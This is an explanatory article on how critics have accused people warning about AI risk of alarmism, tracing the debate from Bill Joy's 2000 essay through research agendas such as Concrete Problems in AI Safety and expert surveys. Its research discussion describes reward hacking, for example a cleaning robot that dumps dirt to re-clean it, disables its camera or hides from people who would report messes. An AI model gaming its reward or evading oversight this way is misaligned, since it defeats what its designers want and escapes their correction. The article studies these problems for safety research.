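# Alarmism and constructive safety work in the debate over AI risk

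## What "alarmist" and "safety measure" mean in this dispute

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), an alarmist is someone accused, rightly or wrongly, of raising more fear about the technology than the evidence supports. *Doomer*, a usually hostile label that became common in 2023, means someone who thinks AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. Critics have applied these labels to researchers, campaigners, newspaper columnists and the heads of AI companies. Many critics also complain that these people give warnings but propose nothing constructive, or propose only that everyone stop.

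Much of the dispute concerns *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that some researchers who study the present harms of AI also use the phrase for dangers that are existential for a particular person or community. A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put his above 95%. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. Such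 figures are hard to compare because people differ over what counts as doom, what period to consider, and whether to assume that someone builds human-level AI. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as GPT-4 was in early 2023.

### Three charges in one word

The Oxford English Dictionary defines "alarmist" narrowly, as "characterized by a tendency to exaggerate potential dangers". The philosophy paper *Democratic Alarmism* starts from this definition. In arguments about AI, people use the word for at least three different faults.

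The charge of alarmism can refer to three faults. The first is overstating the risk. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the idea that AI threatens the existence of the human race "nonsense with no basis in fact". The second is offering no remedy, or none that anyone could carry out. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) complains that proposed solutions are "often highly aspirational and lack details". The third is proposing an extreme remedy. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Chilson objects to "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress".

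A medical case shows why these should be judged separately. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he has a disease she cannot cure. If he thinks she is exaggerating, he needs a second scan or another pathologist's opinion. Her lack of a cure has no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. The diagnosis is still useful without one, since he can put his affairs in order, avoid whatever speeds the disease, or join a trial. Now suppose she recommends amputating his leg. He needs the survival rates with and without the operation, and some idea of whether a milder treatment would work as well, before he can call that extreme.

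Overstatement is the hardest of these charges to settle in the case of AI. *Democratic Alarmism* lists several ways to inflate a threat. A leader can present it as more severe (announcing that a virus kills 5% of those infected while believing that the figure is nearer 1%), as closer in space or time, or as more probable. Leaving things out can have the same effect, since people who hear only about a shocking worst case tend to overrate its likelihood. The paper judges claims about severity and closeness against what the speaker privately believes, and claims about probability against the available information. By the private-belief standard, a researcher who sincerely expects catastrophe and says so is not an alarmist, even if he is badly wrong. Showing that he is one would require evidence that his public estimates differ from his private ones. Some opponents of the warnings also distinguish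 sincere fear from deliberate exaggeration. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers from the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, as well as deep disagreement with them, and reserves its complaint for organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn it against AI.

Others judge the whole warning against the evidence, whatever the speaker believes. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define *threat inflation* as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". A sincere warning can still count as inflated under this definition, but the test requires a disinterested analysis to compare it with. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, prominent researchers' estimates of its likelihood range from almost nothing to near certainty,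 and no analysis is generally accepted.

Both sides try to fill that gap with history. CSIS treats AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine. *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers with dangers that were real, such as the chemicals that were eating away the ozone layer until an international treaty banned them. Both lists are selected examples, so neither shows how often such warnings come true. Counting them can also mislead because, as the sociologist Anthony Giddens noticed, a warning that succeeds in preventing harm looks afterwards like scaremongering. The record of old panics is a reason to ask for evidence, but it cannot replace an examination of the case at hand, as the book's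 website also concludes.

The complaint that someone offers no remedy is much easier to check, because it concerns what that person has published. Checking it requires reading all of their work, since someone who only describes dangers in a television interview may also have written a forty-page policy paper.

Whether a remedy is extreme depends on its drawbacks, the alternatives and the size of the risk, so disputes about extreme remedies are always partly disputes about whether the risk is overstated. A measure that looks absurd if the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand may look modest if the chance is one in two. Bristow and colleagues attribute many disputes over proportionate regulation to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Critics cannot consistently accuse the same person of proposing a drastic remedy and of proposing none, but they can make the weaker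 claim that the person has a drastic aim and no plan for achieving it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make this criticism of schemes to put all advanced AI research under government control. They write that such schemes would make private development illegal and that their advocates have nothing to say about how to persuade China to join.

In practice, the word "alarmist" covers all of this, and it affects the speaker's credibility more than that of any particular claim. Emma Frances Bloomfield, a communication scholar, told the environmental news site Grist in an interview about scientists and medical experts that people who see experts as alarmist or hysterical stop trusting the information those experts give. So a listener who has heard only that someone's remedy goes too far may also discount that person's evidence.

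### What a critic of AI can offer

Here, a *safety measure* is an action that a named kind of actor takes to lower a stated risk from AI. Critics of AI offer four kinds of things, some closer to this definition than others.

A **warning** states that a danger exists, and the best warnings also state how likely and how near it is. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that was purely a warning. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without assigning a task to anyone.

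A **research problem** is something that nobody yet knows how to do and that would lower the risk if somebody did. The best-known example is the *control problem*, which Bristow and colleagues describe as the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want, partly because nobody can spell out what they want in every possible situation. Stating the problem gives researchers something to work on, but it doesn't reduce the danger until they solve it and developers use the solution.

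A **rule for developers** lets development continue under conditions. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe several proposals: licences for developers who build systems with very large amounts of computing power, duties to report customers to the government, and tracking technology inside chips. Companies can also bind themselves, for instance through an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated precaution once an AI system shows a stated capability.

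A **halt** stops some class of AI development. A pause is a halt with an end date or an end condition, while a ban may have neither. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The distinction between a rule and a halt is less sharp than the dispute over halts suggests. A legal cap on computing power regulates every company below the cap and stops every project above it. The precaution in an if-then commitment may itself be to stop. Anyone who accepts such a commitment as constructive safety work but rejects every halt as the absence of a proposal has to explain why stopping counts as a proposal only when it is conditional.

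A warning alone is not a safety measure under this definition, and a research problem becomes one only when a funder or a laboratory takes it up. Rules and halts can both qualify, as long as their advocates say who must act and against which risk. A useless rule can meet the definition as easily as a good one, and from 2023 on people in the field proposed stricter tests.

### The technopanic account

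The case for calling some AI warnings alarmist draws on a theory that Thierer (2013) developed for internet policy in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. The theory begins with the *fear appeal*, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Thierer takes its structure from Douglas Walton, a theorist of argument: a situation is frightening, doing a certain thing will bring it about, and therefore you should not do that thing. In Thierer's first example, violent video games, the frightening situation is that children become violent, the second step is the claim that playing the games will make them violent, and the conclusion is that they must not play.

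Thierer then shows how such an argument can fail. The evidence that games cause violence may be weak. Other causes, such as a child's family or state of mind, may explain the violence better. People who make the argument assume that all children react alike. Even if some games harm some children, a ban does not follow, because parents might screen the games or talk to their children about them. Thierer calls the public form of this reasoning a *technopanic*, in which threat inflation drives the public, politicians and academics to react intensely to a new technology.

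Thierer treats fear appeals as fallacies, which goes a little far. The warning on a bottle of bleach is a legitimate fear appeal with the same structure. His objections all dispute either a premise or the inference from danger to prohibition, so a fear appeal to which none of them applies is a sound warning.

Eleven years later he applied the theory to AI with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley, director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, which published their paper. They grant that AI can do real harm and that many critics discuss it in what they call a levelheaded fashion. Their target is rhetoric intended to terrify the public and policymakers into curbing or halting progress. They give four signs of it:

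- quasi-religious language about godlike powers or the end times;
- repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machines;
- calls for sweeping intervention, such as surveillance of research or control by a world government;
- silence about the costs of any of this.

Some of their examples are strong. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel was explicit about wanting to alarm people, writing in 2023 that panic about AI was necessary because people cannot deal with a danger to the whole species without imagining the worst. The paper is also persuasive on motives. Companies gain when customers believe that a product is powerful enough to be frightening, advocacy groups gain donors, and newspapers gain readers. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that a feature on worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best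 cases. Exaggerated fear also does harm. The authors blame the dread of nuclear weapons for decades of resistance to nuclear power, which they believe has led to deaths.

The four signs work less well as a test for alarmism. Silence about costs is a real fault and easy to check. But a call for sweeping intervention does not show that the speaker is panicking, because a calm person would also propose a large remedy if the danger were large. Motives are a poor guide too. They explain why people might exaggerate, but opponents of regulation also have motives. The paper's advice that policymakers should act on actual harms and leave hypothetical ones alone is too strong even for the bleach bottle, because it would rule out precautions against anything that has not yet happened, however probable.

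### The case against sorting people into camps

The technopanic account divides AI's critics into the levelheaded and the panicked. Bristow and colleagues argue against a different division, between "Ethics" and "Alignment", but much of their argument applies here too. They describe as caricatures the ideas that the Ethics camp cares about present harms such as bias and mistreatment of workers, and that the Alignment camp cares about losing control of a powerful AI. People disagree on many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies hold undemocratic power, and whether freely downloadable models will pose a significant risk. Many hold combinations of answers that fit neither camp. Bristow and colleagues add that both groups want stronger regulation and support many of the same policy proposals.

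Sorting speakers into camps hides this agreement. Once listeners know a speaker's camp, they assume they know the speaker's other views, and they miss the cases that should interest them most, where someone agrees with the other side. Labels contribute to this. The paper lists, among Alignment's grievances, that opponents respond with words like "fearmongering" and "alarmism" instead of arguments. It also records contempt in the other direction, with concerns about discrimination dismissed as "pet issues".

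Weiss-Blatt and colleagues unintentionally provide an illustration. They list Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, among their examples of extreme rhetoric for arguing that competition between AI systems will favour selfish ones that end up supplanting humans. Many pages later, they report that he wants an international agreement that includes China to slow development, and a joint institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Readers may find this plan naive, but they would not learn of it from the list alone.

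Bristow and colleagues wrote an essay, not a survey, and they say they know of no comprehensive map of opinion on AI. They accept that the disagreement is not all misunderstanding, that people differ deeply over how likely an uncontrollable AI is, and that talk of existential risk serves technology companies whether or not the risk is real. Their argument does not settle whether warnings about AI are overstated, but it undermines the habit of judging a proposal by the reputation of whoever makes it. Each statement needs its own assessment, because the same person may issue both a bare warning and a draft rule.

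If "alarmist" means exaggerated, the lack of a proposal does not prove that a warning is alarmist. Anyone who thinks such a warning is alarmist needs a further reason, such as evidence that warnings without proposals mislead or paralyse the people who hear them. A call for a halt specifies an action and can specify who should take it, so anyone who denies that it is a proposal has to find fault with its content, on the grounds of who would enforce the halt, what would end it, or whether the risk would be any lower afterwards.

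## 2000 to 2022: the first charges of alarmism and the reply of a research agenda

Well before intelligent machines could do much harm, critics were accusing people who feared them of raising an alarm without offering a remedy. In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves. He thought one laboratory accident with a self-copying molecular machine could wipe out the living world. Government laboratories had developed nuclear weapons, but companies were developing these new technologies for profit, and he expected that knowledge alone would soon be enough to cause mass destruction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity's risk of extinction was at least 30%.

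### Joy's proposal and his critics

Joy first considered other remedies. Some people wanted humanity to spread into space, but he thought this would abandon almost everyone and that the danger might follow those who left. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the planet's own life. He settled instead on *relinquishment*, his word for limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

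Joy took the control of biological weapons as his model. The United States had stopped developing them without waiting for anyone else, and treaties of 1972 and 1993 then banned biological and chemical weapons. Joy wanted similar inspections on a much larger scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings. He recognized that this would be hard because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and the two look much alike in a commercial laboratory. He expected companies to resist in order to protect their secrets, and he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to win them over. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if they suffered for it personally.

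Joy cited a precedent for the halt he proposed, described how to enforce it and acknowledged its drawbacks, but he never said which research he would forbid or who would decide. He wrote that people would first have to agree, as a species, on what they wanted, and he was still looking for better answers at the end of the essay.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) argued that Joy had tunnel vision and saw the technology clearly but not the society around it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a small nuclear reactor in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, because protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons drastically slowed the technology.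 Genetically modified crops had just met similar resistance from consumers. Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They wrote that nanotechnology existed almost entirely on the drawing board and that robots could not learn in any significant way.

They compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society. They wrote that each had known how to sound the alarm but "thought little about how to respond".

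This was wrong about Joy, who had devoted pages to treaties, inspections and professional oaths. Brown and Duguid never mention relinquishment in their reply. They also weakened their own complaint by crediting Malthus and Wells with helping to prevent the futures those two feared. If a society can act on a warning it has heard, the warning can be useful even when the person who gives it has no plan. Their argument against Joy's forecast was better. In 2000 nobody knew how to build a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old, and Joy had given little reason to think that anyone soon would.

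The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had set Joy worrying, took the proposal more seriously than Brown and Duguid, who did not acknowledge it. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he argued against relinquishment on the ground that these technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

### The profession looks at the long term

For most of the following decade, warnings about AI came from outside the field. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers, set up a panel to examine these warnings. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng among the panel's members. Both later became prominent critics of talk about AI catastrophe.

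The panel doubted that there would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But members also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The sceptics therefore supported research that people who feared losing control would also want.

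Bart Selman, one of the two chairs, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had seemed "too alarmist" and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, which he attributed mainly to machine perception. After half a century of work, computers were beginning to see and hear, so researchers could connect older methods for planning and reasoning to the real world. Opinion changed after the evidence did, without the need for a new remedy.

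Selman still saw no agreement on what to do. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombining DNA in 1975, during a moratorium on the research. The biologists could physically contain their experiments and ban some outright. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because driverless cars need much of the same software. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

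### The Luddite Award

By then the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk had compared AI research to "summoning the demon", as *Fortune* reported in *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015). In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies favourable to new technology, nominated them for its annual mock prize, the Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) said the prize was meant to point out "how misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology can stifle progress".

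The first of the ten nominees was "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking, who touted an AI apocalypse. Others included states that restricted automatic licence plate readers, the American paper industry for opposing electronic labels, and California's governor for vetoing radio tags in driving licences. ITIF invited the public to choose the worst in an online poll, and after a month the alarmists came first with 27% of the vote, well above the 10% that an even split would have given each nominee. The result is still weak evidence of what the public thought about AI, because most voters chose another nominee and the voters in an open poll on a think tank's website are self-selected.

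ITIF said it gave the award because alarmism distracted people from the enormous benefits of AI, and because panic could discourage public and private investment and hold back progress. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that frightening scenarios borrowed from science fiction spooked policymakers. In the report on the nominees, which Gizmodo quoted at length, he wrote that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away and that continued alarm could end all funding except money for controlling AI. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) reproduces his question about which legislator would want to be remembered as godfather of the technology that destroyed humanity.

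Atkinson did not think that Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite, and he called them pioneers of science and technology. He conceded that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe", but he thought Musk's remark about the demon undid some of that good.

This is the best version of ITIF's complaint. A billionaire's most quotable sentence reaches far more people than his research grants do, and it is fair to hold him responsible for its effect. But Atkinson offered no evidence of that effect, such as a programme that lost funding or an investor who withdrew. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described the decade as one of high activity and abundant funding, in which an expected slump in AI research never came. Investment might have grown faster without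 the warnings, but nobody has shown that it would have.

Atkinson also summarized the danger inaccurately. The most influential book on the subject was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Atkinson attributed to Bostrom the view that superintelligent machines would seek to enslave or exterminate people, but Bostrom's central worry was a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently. Such a machine could do harm without wanting to.

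The second nominee on ITIF's list was the group of campaigners, again including Hawking, who wanted a ban on "killer robots", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. This was a specific proposal for governments, and ITIF called it Luddism too. So ITIF objected to warnings whether or not they came with a proposed law.

### What the accused had asked for

Gizmodo connected ITIF's complaint with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Jesse Galef had announced the letter on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). According to Gizmodo, the signatories warned that AI might escape human control and become an apocalyptic threat. The letter itself, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), contains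 no such warning. It opens with the potential benefits of AI, including the end of disease and poverty, and refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". Its one recommendation is more research to make sure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial. The Gizmodo journalist misread the letter despite sympathising with the signatories and objecting to the label.

Musk and Hawking signed the letter, as did more than 8,000 others, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind and two people now known as sceptics, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni. The signatories could agree because the letter did not commit them to a view on how likely a catastrophe was.

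Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote the accompanying list of research topics, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with two colleagues (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Most of their short-term agenda concerns practical matters. They want economists to forecast which jobs machines will take over. They ask who should be liable when a driverless car kills someone, even if such cars halve road deaths. Their questions about autonomous weapons include whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban.

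They list four kinds of work for computer scientists. *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. *Validity* means making sure that a system which meets them doesn't also do something nobody wanted. *Security* means preventing intruders from manipulating the system, and *control* means making sure people can correct it once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity matters most for the later debate. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the system still dangerous if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and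 clean it up again. This behaviour meets the requirement, but the designers should have required a clean floor.

The paper turns only then to machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. Predictions of impossibility have a poor record. For example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The paper argues that the chance of success in AI need not be high to justify some research now, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. The comparison supports a modest amount of research, which is all the paper proposes. It would not support a halt to AI research, which would sacrifice much more and would need a higher estimate of the risk.

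ITIF's second complaint looks odd beside this letter. Atkinson worried that alarm would leave money only for controlling AI rather than enabling it. He treated these as different subjects, but most of the agenda consists of ordinary engineering problems, and nobody can sell a self-driving car that can't be verified. Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Musk gave $10 million for a worldwide programme of such research.

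*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, an ACM Ubiquity blog post that first appeared on Medium in February 2016, attacked the label “Luddite”. It compared ITIF's prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire ridiculed government spending between 1975 and 1988. Proxmire often targeted scientific research, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, thought the fear of public humiliation had discouraged researchers from taking risks. ITIF was thus defending innovation with a method that had harmed it. The post also asked whether supporters of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty or of the agreement to protect the ozone layer were Luddites as well.

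The author accepted that some alarms are bogus, citing fears about vaccines and genetically modified food, and argued that the honest response to a distorted worry is to point out the errors. The rule is sound, but the author broke it a few paragraphs later by dismissing Atkinson as someone who, to the author's knowledge, had contributed nothing of substance to science or technology.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

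In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which they tried to keep talk of apocalypse out of the discussion of AI risk. Three worked at Google Brain and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper is about accidents, which the researchers defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system its designer had meant to do something else. They thought AI would very probably be overwhelmingly beneficial to humanity.

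Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" didn't call these scenarios impossible, but argued that people could discuss accidents productively without them, and that invoking them led to speculative, imprecise arguments, as critics had complained. Faults such as a wrong goal already appeared in ordinary machine learning, where people could study them.

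Much of the paper concerns *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The reward formula stands in for what the designer wants. The authors illustrate their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and sort the problems by where the design goes wrong.

The designer may have written down the wrong goal. If the robot earns its reward only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way, because the reward gives the vase no value. This is the problem of **negative side effects**. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in an office that the robot might damage.

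In **reward hacking**, the robot finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of its task, as Russell's vacuum cleaner does. Suppose the robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. It could earn that reward by cleaning the office, but also by switching off its camera, covering the mess with something opaque, or hiding from people who would tell it about new messes.

Sometimes the designer knows what the right behaviour is, but frequent checks are impractical. For example, an office robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a mobile phone that someone has dropped. If it asked every employee about every object, the office would soon stop using it. **Scalable oversight** is the problem of training the robot to do the right thing when people can answer only a few of its questions.

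Even with the right goal, a system can cause harm while it learns. A robot improves its mopping by trying different techniques, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. **Safe exploration** means learning by trial and error without making irreversible mistakes. A robot that has learned to clean offices may also be dangerous on a factory floor, where its learned behavior is no longer suitable. Researchers call a difference between the training environment and the real one *distributional shift*, and **robustness to distributional shift** means that a system detects the difference and still behaves sensibly.

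The paper's discussion of side effects gives an example of work on such a problem. The obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but the simplest version of this penalty would give it a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. The penalty grows with the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀, so the robot would lose reward when anyone changed the room.

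A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so it doesn't penalize the robot for what others do. But standing still can be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could instead compare the robot's behaviour with a plan known to be safe, even if clumsy, and let the robot improve on it. All these versions also depend on how the robot represents the room. A spinning fan, for example, could count as a constant part of the scene or as continual change.

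"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a robot for its potential to cause effects, even if it never uses that potential. A cleaning robot shouldn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to spill any. One existing measure of this potential is *empowerment*, the most information, in bits, that the robot's actions can carry about the future state of the world. A robot locked in a small room has little empowerment, and giving it a key would increase it.

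Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls things, not how much its actions matter. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit because the agent can only press it or not. If somebody in the room writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at a maximum even though it affects only a notebook. Penalizing empowerment could also backfire by giving the robot a reason to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. The paper presented these ideas as preliminary and asked for better ones.

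Although its example robot was fictional, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described problems that were concrete in the sense of being "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. It suggested experiments for each of the five. For side effects, a researcher could build a simple simulated room with a block to move and many vases in the way, then test whether a system learned to avoid the vases without being told to. Two researchers who disagreed completely about superintelligence could run this test and agree on the result, which gave critics who complained of vague fears something specific to examine.

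These research problems, however, were not yet safety measures. The paper also attributed every fault to a system's technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original paper's problems with real cases and looked for aspects of the risk that such a classification leaves out.

The emphasis on present-day systems had another drawback. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, so authors explained it with small examples to keep it concrete. They welcomed the overlap but warned that a method that works on today's systems may fail on more powerful ones and give people a false sense of security. Later critics also worried about *safetywashing*, or presenting ordinary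 gains in AI capability as progress in safety. *Concrete Problems* answered the complaint that people worried about AI had nothing to work on, but by design it didn't try to show that their larger fears were justified.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016 Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that the surveys of expert opinion in Bostrom's book had polled the wrong people, and he had conducted his own. He asked the 193 Fellows of AAAI, researchers whom the society had honoured for their work, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty of them replied.

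| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of the respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studied AI governance, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November, in "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, and he explicitly disclaimed one in his book. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's 92.5% included one of the best-known people worried about the risk.

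The reply refutes the headline, because astronomers who expected an asteroid to hit the Earth in sixty years would also choose "more than 25 years". Etzioni's figures do support a narrower claim, that in 2016 few of the Fellows thought the matter urgent or would have supported immediate and drastic action. The 20 who answered "never" presumably had no reason to fear superintelligence at all.

In another survey that year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers about danger directly. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth responded. The question was how machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would affect humanity in the long run. According to Critch and Krueger, the median probability was 25% for a good outcome and 20% for an extremely good one, against 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely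 bad one, such as human extinction. Some 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less. Like the letter of January 2015, these answers combined optimism about AI with support for more research on its risks.

Etzioni supported safety research. He had signed that letter, and Russell and colleagues quote an earlier paper of his, with Daniel Weld, which predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found "some credible means of making them safe". He and Russell agreed on much of the work that needed doing, but disagreed about whether it was reasonable to give human extinction as the reason for it.

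In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected dozens of terms that critics had applied to researchers worried about AI or to their ideas, including "alarmism", "luddite", "technopanic" and "paranoid". Two of the terms, "doom-and-gloom" and "Terminator-like fantasies", come from Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy. Yampolskiy in turn called people who reject all concern about AI "AI Risk Deniers" and compared them to people who deny climate change.

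The comparison fails in an important way because climate scientists can measure warming, but nobody can test a superintelligent machine that doesn't exist, as Yampolskiy acknowledged. He therefore used the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future systems. He was right that skill at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. But he also appealed to a consensus within the AI safety community, which people who think the risk is negligible rarely join.

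### The fear of crying wolf

Researchers who took existential risk seriously had their own reasons to worry about alarmism. Critch and Krueger, who worked at Berkeley and the University of Montreal, proposed 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. Their report also describes social conditions that would make a catastrophe more likely, such as a race between developers who cut corners on safety, or people becoming unable to discuss the danger properly.

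The first cause they name is alarmism. They argue that if people raise too many concerns about existential safety that prove unreasonable on reflection, others may come to regard the whole subject as inflammatory. They cite work by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz on the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore later ones. On this account, people who give unfounded warnings about AI harm their own cause, because others may then ignore a well-founded warning.

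Critch and Krueger also described the opposite danger, citing research that suggests climate scientists may have systematically understated risks to avoid seeming alarmist. An association with science fiction can have a similar effect, because it makes a serious subject look like entertainment. A researcher who fears being called alarmist may keep quiet about a real danger, and the public hears a more reassuring story than the experts believe. Critch and Krueger wanted someone to check whether AI researchers felt able to express their views honestly to one another and in public. They admitted that none of their 29 research directions would help with this, and recommended social science instead.

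By their reasoning, whether a warning does this kind of damage depends on whether it proves reasonable when people examine it, not on whether it comes with a remedy.

Fear of looking extreme may also have limited which remedies worried people would discuss. Katja Grace, who had led the 2016 survey, made this case in her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She wrote that if someone might build a machine that kills everyone, an obvious response is to try to stop people from building it, at least until they know whether it is safe. Yet in her experience, people concerned about extinction had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI down. They had spent years on the extremely ambitious project of designing a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, but rejected slowing down because it would require too many people to cooperate.

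Grace went through the reasons she had heard, including that nobody can stop a valuable technology. She listed technologies that had looked valuable but that people had held back or abandoned, including human cloning, nuclear power and some genetic research, and she recalled the moratorium on recombining DNA that preceded the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Most of these cases are weaker precedents than they look, because few of the technologies promised as much money or military power as AI, but they do refute the claim that restraint never works.

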